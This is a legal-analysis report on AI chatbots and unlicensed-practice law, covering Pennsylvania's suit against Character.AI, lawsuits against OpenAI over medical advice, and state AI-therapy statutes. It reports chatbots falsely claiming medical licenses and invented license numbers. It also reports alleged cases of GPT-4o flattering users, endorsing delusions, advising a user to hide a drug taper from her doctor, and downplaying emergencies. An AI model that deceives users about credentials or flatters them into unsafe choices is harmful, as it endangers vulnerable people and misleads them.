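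Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Pangram is a proprietary black box and that the study cites only one working paper for its accuracy. It also argues that the study ignores economic and political reasons for going to court without a lawyer, such as weaker federal enforcement. The second objection is stronger. Pangram flagged only one in 800 documents from before 2023, so it is not producing many false alarms, but a rise in AI-written complaints does not show that the people filing them would not have sued without AI.

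The AI-flagged complaints look more professional. Cohen-Sasson found that they had a median of 6 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 in other free-form complaints from the same period. But they did no better in court. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the others, and plaintiffs' win rates did not differ significantly. Timing may explain part of the gap in dismissals, because flagged complaints tend to be more recent, and recent cases that have already ended are more likely to have been dismissed quickly.

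Shah and Levy corrected for this problem by comparing cases over the same length of time, and found that outcomes for self-represented people had barely changed. Dismissals went from about 60 to 63 percent of resolved cases, and outright wins stayed below 1 percent. But by the second quarter of 2025, the first 180 days of these cases were producing more than two and a half times as many docket entries in the average court as before. Part of the increase came from a larger number of cases, but each case also generated about 38 percent more entries, and an opposing party like Nippon Life has to respond to every motion.

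Neither study shows whether AI advice left any particular plaintiff worse off. Lawyers are most likely to turn away people with weak claims, so those people may also be the most likely to ask a chatbot instead. Dela Torre had a lawyer, who had already told her the case was over.

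## Pennsylvania v. Character.AI: a chatbot that claimed a medical license

Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character.AI after a chatbot told a state investigator that it was a licensed doctor. The suit starts from a simpler fact than Nippon Life's, which has to persuade a judge that ChatGPT's help with a lawsuit was the practice of law. *Pennsylvania Charges Character.AI with Unlicensed Practice of Medicine* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, calls the suit the first by state regulators against a chatbot developer for practicing medicine without a license.

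Character.AI lets people create characters with distinct personalities and chat with characters that others have made. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's petition, the service had more than 20 million monthly users and over 18 million user-created characters when the board sued on May 1, 2026.

### A conversation with "Emilie"

William King, an investigator for the department, opened a free account in Harrisburg with his state email address. He created a character for himself, searched for "psychiatry" and found many results. He chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

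King wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The bot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if it could do the assessment itself, to see whether medication might help. It answered, "technically, I could", because this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practiced for seven years and registered with the British medical regulator. When King asked about Pennsylvania, the bot said it was licensed there too and had done "a stint in Philadelphia". It gave its license number as PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical license number.

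Users had interacted with "Emilie" about 45,500 times by April 17. The petition does not state how many of those users were in Pennsylvania, asked about a license or believed the answer. The board's evidence is one conversation, in which Emilie claimed a Pennsylvania license only after being asked directly.

### An old statute and a short request

As Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* points out, the board relied on the decades-old Medical Practice Act, so it did not need a law about AI. The act forbids unlicensed people to practice medicine, purport to practice it, or "hold forth" as authorized to practice it. The board doesn't have to show that the bot injured anyone, which helps its case because its only witness was running a test.

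If the court finds unlawful practice, the act requires it to issue an injunction that lasts until the offender gets a license. Character Technologies, which runs the service, is a corporation and cannot get a medical license, so an injunction against it would in effect be permanent.

The board asked for no money, only that the company "cease and desist from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery". Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced that the state was also seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case went on, but the petition does not request one. By early December, seven months later, the court does not appear to have ruled on an injunction of either kind.

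An order that used the board's wording would do little more than repeat the statute. The company would not know from it whether to delete every doctor character, stop the characters from claiming licenses, or stop them from discussing symptoms. These are very different changes, so a useful injunction would have to specify one.

### Why the board charged the claim and not the advice

"Emilie" might have broken the law by claiming a license, which is holding out, and by discussing a man's symptoms and offering to assess him, which might be practicing medicine. Public accounts of the case tend not to separate the two. The governor's office wanted to stop bots from posing as professionals "and providing medical advice", and Hooper Lundy's summary mentions diagnosis, assessment and treatment. But the petition has a single count, and its specific allegations are that the character used the title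 of psychiatrist and gave a false license number.

Holding out is much easier to prove than diagnosis or treatment. The state keeps the register of medical licenses, so it can check a license number quickly, and King's account of the chat supplies the rest of the evidence. To win on the advice, the board would have to show that the bot diagnosed or treated him. The bot mentioned depression to a man who had just described its best-known symptoms, as a friend or a leaflet might. In the petition's account, it offered to assess him but did not do so or recommend a drug. The company would also have a stronger free speech defense against a claim based on the advice, because a state can more easily justify banning false claims to a license than banning advice, the kind of speech at issue in *Chiles v. Salazar*.

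The drawback is that the board could win without changing the advice the chatbots give. Character.AI could block license numbers but still let its psychiatrist characters discuss medication. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026) warns of possibly sweeping implications for health technology companies. That seems too strong if the court decides only what the board alleged, since the ruling would pose little risk to a company whose symptom checker never claims to be a doctor.

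The holding-out theory also has a gap, because Character Technologies never called itself a psychiatrist. The board accuses it of "allowing" a character to hold itself out as a doctor, but the provisions the board cites forbid people to present themselves this way and do not mention allowing others to. The governor's office reads the act as covering any "individual or entity", which would make the company a possible offender, but the board still has to persuade the court that the bot's statements were the company's.

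### Was it only a story?

The company has raised two of its likely defenses to the press rather than in a court filing. *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026) reported a spokesperson's statement that the service already had disclaimers before the suit, warning that characters are not real and "should be treated as fiction". The spokesperson would not discuss the lawsuit. The other defenses, about user-made characters, immunity and free speech, come from commentators or from general law.

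The fiction defense has some merit. An actor can play a surgeon on television without a medical license. "You are her patient" reads like a stage direction, and King had made a character for himself, so the company could argue that he and the chatbot were both playing parts. A user who wants a hospital drama might not want repeated reminders that the doctor is software.

Pennsylvania can answer that the bot asked whether the user wanted to book an assessment, which a television surgeon doesn't ask viewers. The bot also gave a false answer to King's factual question about his home state. A person who is actually depressed may find it hard to tell where the fiction ends, especially if the bot never breaks character. The board could make this point more strongly if it had a transcript from a real patient.

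Disclaimers have the same problem, because a general label on the page appears beside a specific false statement in the chat. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that she wasn't convinced such warnings get through to users. The parts of the act that the board quotes contain no exception for disclaimers, unlike the Texas law, which exempts legal software that carries a clear notice. The company could still argue that nobody "holds forth" as a doctor on a page that labels everything as fiction, and the wording of the act doesn't rule out that argument.

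### Section 230 and the question of who wrote the words

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It overrides inconsistent state laws and has no exception for practice acts. The protection does not cover information that the service helped create or develop.

Courts deciding whether Section 230 applies look at whose information the claim depends on, not at how the plaintiff labels the defendant. Gadget Review's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.AI for Playing Doctor Without a License* is therefore too quick to argue that the state avoids Section 230 immunity by treating the company as a medical practitioner rather than a host. If a new label were enough, any plaintiff could avoid it by choosing the right one.

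The information in this case probably has two sources. Duane Morris describes the character as user-created, although the petition does not say who made "Emilie". If a user did, that user probably wrote the description "Doctor of psychiatry", and Character.AI only hosted it. But the company's model generated the conversation, including the license number. The company therefore has a decent immunity argument against the allegation about the title but a weak one against the allegation about the license number, so the board would do well to rely on the number.

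Character.AI might reply that its model was only following the user's instructions. Kindroid, a rival companion service, gave White a similar explanation, saying that when a user has set up a character as a physician and asks for a license number, the model produces "plausible-sounding output that matches the role".

A 2008 federal case about a housing website, Roommates.com, suggests how a court might respond. The site required users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and matched them by their answers. The Ninth Circuit denied it immunity for that part of the service because the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content. The site kept its immunity for an open comment box where users wrote whatever they liked. Character.AI did more than Roommates.com, since its model wrote the false sentence itself. However, the decision does not bind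 a Pennsylvania court. Character.AI's position would also be stronger if a user had dictated the license number and the bot had only repeated it.

### Five other services with fake doctors

A month after Pennsylvania sued, the nonprofit newsroom Spotlight PA ran the test of other chatbots that White described, using a method similar to King's. It searched articles and message boards to find ten popular companion and role-playing services. Bots on five of them gave false Pennsylvania license numbers: Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI.

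Responsibility depends partly on whether the company offered the fake doctor to the public or the user had to create it. Talkie already offered "Dr. Jenna", which had more than 37,000 "connectors". It suggested depression, claimed five years of practice and gave its license number as 12345. The Replika character first said that it couldn't give advice and told the reporter to contact a healthcare provider. It gave a false license number only after the reporter had instructed it that it was a doctor. Replika still let its bot invent the credential, which is what a licensing board cares about most.

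Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. This makes it hard for the companion companies to argue that false license numbers are an unavoidable result of using a language model. The general chatbots may still give bad advice, which a rule against claiming a license does not address. Kraschnewski co-wrote a study in which physicians judged the diagnoses of common language models accurate about 76 percent of the time. She said the models' error rate was more than double an average doctor's.

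The test was small, and the newsroom picked the services from articles and forums, so the result of five out of ten cannot be used to estimate a rate for the whole industry. It does show that the practice continued after one company was sued.

Pennsylvania's AI task force had twelve employees and had received 18 complaints between February and mid-May. Its first lawsuit was against Character.AI. The investigation took only one free account and one conversation, and the board could write nearly the same petition about "Dr. Jenna". But each suit can produce an order against only one operator, and people who want a doctor character can move to another site in minutes. A statute aimed at bots that pose as professionals would at least apply to every operator at once.

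The suit had some effect on companies that were not part of it. Replika told White that it had "taken measures" to address "valid concerns" in Pennsylvania's case, but did not say what the measures were. Kindroid would not comment on possible legal action, and the other three companies did not answer questions about their safeguards.

There is less evidence about Character.AI's own response. Smith (2026), an editor at the news site Lehigh Daily, tried the service on May 5, the day the state announced the suit, and a character claimed to be a "trained, licensed mental health professional", but that was too early to expect a fix. More worryingly, the television station WNEP said a bot had given it the license number of an actual doctor, according to a list of press coverage from the Shapiro Administration. A careful user who looked up that number would have found a valid license.

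### Bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and set out to sell its business. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Pennsylvania's suit sought no money, so it can only have been a small part of these problems. The company had also faced lawsuits from families over suicide and self-harm by teenagers, and one from Kentucky.

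A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against the company that files. This automatic stay has an exception for governments enforcing their police or regulatory powers, which lets a state continue its case and enforce an injunction but not collect a money judgment. To decide whether the exception applies, courts ask whether the government is protecting the public or its own finances. A medical board's action seeking only an injunction fits the exception closely, so the bankruptcy probably did not stop Pennsylvania's case.

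The sale is a bigger problem for the board. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". An injunction against Character Technologies would achieve little once someone else ran the characters, and the board might have to argue about whether the order bound the buyer. But the Medical Practice Act would still apply to the buyer's own conduct. The board could send King back to the site after the sale and sue the new owner, though it would have to start again.

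Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court on October 14 about the company's safety and privacy problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's attorney general signed it and that the issues included chatbots posing as doctors. The notice did not oppose a sale but reserved the states' right to object later. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that one concern was that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors' access. A buyer could also remove any filter for license claims that the company had added without a court order.

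The states' later objections were mostly about data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that the contract form for bidders left out all nine conditions the states had set. In November, 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, they said the company's data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The main bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed on November 13. The judge allowed its opening bid of $10 million only if Character.AI named the bidder's backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

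*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney is to pay a separate $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for December 7 and 8, and Character.ai expects to close them around the end of the month.

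The company denies selling data to a data buyer. It says that user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories, and that the accounts of users under 18 will not be transferred. If an adult told "Emilie" about their depression, that conversation would therefore pass to an investment firm's new subsidiary. A real psychiatrist would have owed that person a professional duty of confidentiality. Pennsylvania petitioned over a false claim to a license and did not ask the court to impose that duty on anyone.

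## Lawsuits against OpenAI over medical advice

Pennsylvania based its case against Character.AI on an investigator's test of the chatbot. In 2026, ChatGPT users and their families sued OpenAI in San Francisco over injuries and deaths that they blame on the chatbot's medical advice. They accuse the company of practicing medicine without a license. California's ban on unlicensed practice does not provide damages for patients, so the plaintiffs have to use other laws to sue over alleged violations of it.

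### Who is suing

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student, died of an accidental overdose on May 31, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on May 12, 2026. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drug use, but that a newer model began coaching him in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). On the day he died, it allegedly recommended combining Xanax, a prescription sedative, with kratom, a supplement. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* reports that the Xanax was supposed to relieve nausea from the kratom. OpenAI replied that Nelson had used an earlier version that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

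Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, attempted suicide in March 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, dated July 1, 2026, alleges that the model GPT-4o spoke to him as Jesus, endorsed his delusions and encouraged the attempt. OpenAI responded that its models encourage users to seek real-world help (Dunya News, *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness*, 2026). In mid-October, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covered a suit by a man who says ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment. This may be a separate case, because Lines had sued three months earlier.

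The most recent of these suits concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy and died in February 2026. Her parents sued on October 27. The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to the family's lawyers (Colliander 2026, *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*). ChatGPT allegedly helped her cut her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams to zero (EconoTimes 2026, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*). It also allegedly told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue after she had seizures, according to the Israeli news site ynet (גואטה 2026, *אל תספרי לרופא*). OpenAI told ynet that newer versions are better at recognizing situations that need urgent attention. The alleged unlicensed practice is the tapering schedule (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy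 Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

### Scott Winters and the recliner

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI in July. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) describes how a chatbot allegedly went from giving general information to providing treatment.

Winters started using ChatGPT in June 2024, after doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms for about two years. When he asked that October why his thigh went numb, GPT-4o listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By March 2025, it was giving him a dosing schedule for two supplements and offering to adjust the schedule to his symptoms.

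On June 8, 2025, he became so dizzy that he had to abandon a sermon. Emergency staff examined him and said he appeared stable. GPT-4o diagnosed dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". He took leave and spent most of his time in a recliner. On June 10 he was too dizzy to walk, so he sent GPT-4o a photograph from the floor, and it explained how to get back to the chair.

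Over the next few weeks, GPT-4o told Winters when to take hydroxyzine, a sedating antihistamine, and approved a combination of two antidepressants. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". It allegedly told him that his condition would not be serious until he had at least eight more episodes.

Winters then mentioned tenderness in his groin, and GPT-4o replied that it was "not something dangerous". Within hours, on July 13, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, with clots in both lungs. His doctors concluded that the clots had formed because he had moved so little. One wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

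The complaint includes a chart meant to show that warnings to see a professional disappeared as Winters used ChatGPT more. It also records passing references to a neurologist and "a skilled provider" in June 2025, so Hansen overstates the case in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* by writing that, after one early conversation, ChatGPT never told Winters to seek a doctor's opinion. OpenAI will presumably point to these references, but they are weaker evidence for the company because ChatGPT also gave a diagnosis in the same conversations and suggested that he could probably recover without medication.

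An OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT is not designed to substitute for a healthcare provider, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026). That statement may help the company show that it warned users, but it is not a defense to the licensing charge, because someone who diagnoses people without a license is practicing unlawfully even if he tells them he is no substitute for a doctor.

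### How a licensing ban becomes a claim for damages

Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code forbids anyone without a valid physician's certificate to practice medicine, attempt to practice it, or hold themselves out as practicing it. The state can punish violations. To get damages, Winters and Lines use negligence per se, which in California works through section 669 of the Evidence Code. The court presumes that a defendant was careless if the plaintiff proves four things:

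1. The defendant violated a statute.
2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The injury came from the kind of event that the statute was meant to prevent.
4. The injured person belongs to the class of people that the statute was meant to protect.

Normally Winters would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. If he establishes the presumption, the burden of proof shifts to OpenAI, which must prove that it acted as a prudent company trying to obey the law would have. That could be awkward for OpenAI because its main argument will probably be that the licensing law does not apply to it.

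Lines's complaint is dated three weeks before Winters's and contains nearly the same licensing count, although ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* presents Winters's suit as the first to test negligence per se against a generative chatbot's design. The court has grouped Winters's suit with others under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", so one ruling on the theory could affect several plaintiffs.

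### Did OpenAI violate the statute?

Winters has a better argument here than Pennsylvania would have had if it had charged Character.AI over "Emilie's" advice. The character offered an assessment, while GPT-4o allegedly diagnosed Winters, confirmed the diagnosis when he asked, and planned his treatment. Wan's tapering schedule also looks like treatment. In Nelson's case, recommending Xanax for nausea resembles prescribing, but helping someone choose a drug to take for fun is not obviously medicine, however dangerous.

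The plaintiffs still have to show that OpenAI practiced medicine through its software. California Civil Code section 1714.46(b), which Lines cites, helps them a little by barring a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot make that argument about GPT-4o, but it can still argue that the conversations were not medical practice or that the user's own decisions caused the injury.

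California also exempts some unlicensed practitioners, such as alternative healers. According to the two complaints, the exemption does not cover anyone who recommends stopping a prescription drug, creates a risk of serious harm, or fails to disclose the lack of a license. The first of these conditions fits Wan's parents' case very closely. The exemption might suggest a workable rule for advice bots, since a company could train a model never to recommend stopping a prescribed drug without the prescriber's involvement.

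Winters and Lines also rely on AB 489, a newer California law that bars AI systems from implying that a licensed human is providing care. It took effect on January 1, 2026, after Nelson, Lines and Winters were harmed but before Wan died. Another problem for Winters is that the complaint does not quote ChatGPT claiming a license. It argues that the chatbot implied one by sounding authoritative and using Winters's medical history. If that were enough, almost any confident answer about someone's health would break the law.

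### Did the violation cause the injury?

Winters's doctors gave him two explanations, which support slightly different cases against OpenAI. If weeks in the recliner produced the clots, the advice to rest caused his injury. But the doctors also thought small clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If so, some clots could have formed before he got the advice, and the advice mainly delayed his treatment. He could win with either explanation, although OpenAI would point out that emergency staff had also examined him in June and found him stable.

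This count is much harder for Lines to prove. His medical allegations mostly concern what GPT-4o told him about nerve pain and his medication in late April 2025, weeks after the suicide attempt, so that advice cannot have caused it. His claims about the chatbot's design and its religious role-play fit his injury far better.

New York's highest court addressed a more general difficulty in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926). A woman became paralyzed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no medical license. The court held that his lack of a license did not prove negligence, because it had not itself injured her. She had to show that he had treated her without proper skill. New York's legislature later changed the rule for unlicensed medical practice.

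A California court does not have to follow *Brown*, but OpenAI can borrow its reasoning. It can argue that bad advice harmed Winters, not the missing license, since excellent advice from GPT-4o would have left him unharmed even though OpenAI was unlicensed. If he has to prove that the advice was bad by a doctor's standard, negligence per se gives him little advantage over ordinary negligence. His answer is that states require licenses because untrained people tend to give bad advice, so his injury is the kind of harm the legislature had in mind.

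### The kind of harm and the people protected

That answer also covers the requirement about the kind of harm, which should be the easiest for Winters to meet. A man who trusts an unqualified diagnosis and gets to the hospital too late suffers almost exactly the harm that licensing laws are meant to prevent. Wan's parents could make the same argument about a drug taper that no doctor supervised. But a chatbot that claims to be Jesus is dangerous for reasons that have little to do with medical training.

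The complaint describes the protected class as members of the public who seek medical care. But Winters lives in Florida and was most recently the pastor of a church in North Carolina. Under the rule used to prosecute Christian Hageseth in California, medicine is practiced where the patient is. OpenAI could argue that any unlicensed practice took place outside California, and that California's medical licensing law does not protect patients in other states. Winters could reply that the company designed and ran the service from San Francisco. He could also try to rely on the practice act of the state where he was living, though he has not pleaded one. Wan lived in Seattle, so her parents may face the same objection. Lines does not face it because Lines lives in California.

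All these plaintiffs also have claims that do not depend on a license. Winters alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to flatter users and keep them talking, and that the company failed to warn them about medical errors. As in Nippon Life's case, a claim about the chatbot's design is probably stronger than one about the missing license.

### What the Unfair Competition Law adds

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. "Unlawful" covers violations of other statutes, so a company that breaks the licensing law in its business may also break the UCL. Private plaintiffs can therefore use the UCL to enforce the licensing law, which otherwise only the state enforces.

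This kind of claim is a poor way to get compensation. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and the court can order refunds and injunctions but not damages. A refund of a few monthly fees would cover little of the cost of a stay in intensive care. Lines wants his subscription fees back. Winters, who subscribed only in June 2025, also argues that he gave OpenAI valuable personal data as payment.

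The more important remedy is an injunction, which could change the product for everyone. Winters asks the court to make OpenAI:

- refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment;
- end a conversation automatically when the user needs immediate medical help;
- destroy GPT-4o and delete training data that came from its users;
- suspend ChatGPT Health, a product OpenAI launched in January 2026, until independent auditors find it safe.

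The request for refusals would affect many people, since more than 230 million use ChatGPT for medical advice each week, according to the plaintiff's own complaint. Ending conversations in an emergency could be harmful if the chatbot stopped before telling the user to call an ambulance. An audit of ChatGPT Health is a more sensible request, because it concerns a current product and would produce evidence about its safety. Destroying GPT-4o would do little for current users if OpenAI has already withdrawn it.

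### State suits against OpenAI

States can sue without an injured patient, but those suing OpenAI seem to have avoided licensing law. Eight states had sued by late October. A headline in Realtid, the Swedish outlet that published Colliander's report, quotes the accusation that the company "lies to parents", which is a charge of deception. Florida had sued earlier, and its Attorney General bases the state's authority on its consumer protection act and common law. Like Winters and Lines, Florida wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

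The FTC took the same approach with DoNotPay. The approach has another advantage here, because a state does not have to prove that a particular conversation caused a death. As with DoNotPay, though, winning might not change the advice the product gives.

### How good is the advice?

The lawsuits involve people who came to serious harm, so they cannot show how often chatbots give bad advice or how often they help. Controlled studies can measure this better, though the main ones tested models that are now old.

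In a randomized trial by the Oxford Internet Institute, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they normally would. Chatbot users chose the right course of action less than half the time, about as often as the control group.

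When given the full scenario, the models identified a relevant condition in about 94 percent of cases. ArentFox Schiff attributes the gap mostly to users who left out symptoms and chatbots that failed to ask about them. But missing information explains only part of the problem. Knowing whether to go to the hospital matters more to a patient like Winters than the name of the disease, and the models recommended the right level of care only about 56 percent of the time even with the full scenario.

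Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested that decision in ChatGPT Health. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions across 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each one under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 percent of the true emergencies. Its advice was far more likely to change when the description included false reassurance about the symptoms. It failed to show a crisis message in 10 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts.

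These results are bad, and they concern a product OpenAI built for health questions. But they do not give an error rate for real conversations, because real emergencies may differ from the written cases and users can add information. The test also did not measure what the same patients would have done without ChatGPT. Some would have called a doctor, and others would have waited at home.

Warnings have become rarer too. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sonali Sharma and colleagues put 500 medical questions to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for 2022 models to about 1 percent for 2025 models. The study compared generations of models, whereas Winters alleges that the warnings faded as he used one model. A warning on every answer might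 not have stopped him, but its absence makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that he ignored one.

There is good evidence that AI medical advice helps when a clinician stays involved. In a study of 39,849 patient visits at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, clinicians with an assistant based on GPT-4o made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI helped run the study. Winters used a model from the same family, but at Penda a clinician examined the patient and could reject the model's suggestions.

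Newer models probably give better advice. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant had reduced problems with the accuracy of health information by 71 percent, according to ArentFox Schiff. More than 260 physicians contributed to the work, which included reviews of over 700,000 responses. But a model can give accurate information and still fail to tell someone to go to the hospital, and none of these studies tested the models that OpenAI released in the second half of 2026. Repeating the 60 emergency cases on those models would cost little, and the results would be more useful to a judge considering Winters's request to suspend ChatGPT Health than Winters's old conversations with GPT-4o.

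## State laws written for AI: therapy bans and protected titles

Pennsylvania used an old statute against Character.AI, and Nippon Life relies on an even older one against OpenAI. Both have to argue that rules written for human practitioners also cover a company's software. Since 2025, several legislatures have passed laws that mention AI directly, most of them about mental health.

Some of these laws forbid companies to offer AI therapy at all, while others mainly forbid them to call a bot a therapist or a doctor. A New York bill would go further and let users sue over advice in many licensed professions, whatever the bot called itself.

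News reports tend to confuse bans on offering therapy with bans on claiming to offer it. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. But for companies, the Colorado and Tennessee laws restrict only claims, so neither stops a company from offering the same product under another description.

### Illinois: therapy needs a licensed human

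Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law on August 1, 2025 (Illinois General Assembly, *Therapy Resources Oversight*, 2025). It forbids any "individual, corporation, or entity" from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy "through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence".

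This wording would have helped Nippon Life, because OpenAI could not have argued over whether a "person" includes a company or a chatbot.

It is harder to say what counts as therapy. The act defines it as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health, and read literally, "improve" could cover a yoga class. The act's list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers, counselors and music therapists but leaves out physicians. The drafters probably wanted to exempt doctors from the act's limits on using AI, but read literally, the act bans psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy.

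A licensed therapist can still delegate two kinds of work to AI. The first is administrative work, such as scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. The second is work that supports the therapy without therapeutic contact with the client, such as preparing notes, analyzing anonymized data and finding referrals. The therapist remains fully responsible for the results. Before using AI to record or transcribe a session, the therapist must notify the client in writing and get the client's consent, which the client cannot give just by accepting general terms of use.

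The therapist may not let AI:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate with clients therapeutically;
- produce recommendations or treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The last of these has no exception for human review. A transcription tool that detected signs of suicidal thinking and alerted the therapist might therefore be illegal, which seems a bad result for a law meant to protect clients.

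The act exempts religious counseling, peer support from people with "lived experience", and self-help materials that are available to the public and do not purport to offer therapy. A bot has no lived experience, so a company would have to rely on the self-help exemption.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and, after a hearing, can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act gives injured clients no express right to sue. It also does not define what counts as one violation, so the department would have to decide whether to count apps, users or conversations.

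### How the other six differ

Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont also ban the service itself. Nevada's law, which took effect a month before Illinois's, bans some services and some claims.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from offering AI that is "specifically programmed" to do what would be professional mental health care if a human did it. Companies also may not suggest that their AI can provide such care, or call the AI a therapist, psychiatrist or doctor. Under Tennessee's law, as quoted by LexBlog (2026), developers and deployers may not "advertise or represent to the public" that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional.

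| State | In force | What a company may not do | Enforcement against companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 1, 2025 | Offer AI specifically programmed for mental health care, or claim that its AI can provide it | State agency can sue for up to $15,000 per violation |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Offer mental health services through AI without a mental health professional | Attorney general and private lawsuits |
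| Rhode Island | June 22, 2026 | Offer therapy through AI without a licensed professional | State agency can investigate, but the act sets no penalty for this |
| Tennessee | July 1, 2026 | Present AI as a qualified mental health professional | Private lawsuits, and $5,000 per violation |
| Maine | July 29, 2026 | Offer therapy through AI without a licensed professional | Civil penalties under the unfair trade practices law |
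| Colorado | August 12, 2026 | Claim that AI provides psychotherapy or equals a licensed therapist | Attorney general and district attorneys, up to $20,000 per violation |

The Tennessee penalty comes from BillTrack50's bill summary (2026), and the Colorado penalty from a Colorado General Assembly fiscal note (2026). Maine's bill originally had a $10,000 penalty like Illinois's, but the enacted law relies on the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act, according to the law firm Orrick.

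Rhode Island's ban may be the weakest. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) penalizes only breaches of confidentiality. The state's health agency can write regulations and investigate a company that offers AI therapy, but the state might have to rely on an older law to penalize the company for offering it.

Vermont has stronger enforcement, but its definition of mental health services may leave a gap. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) says these services work through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and it defines a therapeutic decision as a *final* clinical determination about diagnosis or treatment. A company could argue that its bot only makes suggestions and leaves every final decision to the user. The wording would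 support this argument, though a judge might find it too clever. The act's list of mental health professionals also includes unlicensed psychotherapists, so it requires a human but not necessarily a licensed one.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) is stricter with therapists than with companies. A therapist may let AI communicate therapeutically with a client only while the therapist takes part in real time. A company without a therapist only has to avoid certain claims, such as that a user's data has protection comparable to therapist-client confidentiality. This rule would be useful for a service like Character.AI, whose chats can pass to a new owner in a sale, but it does not require the company to keep anything secret.

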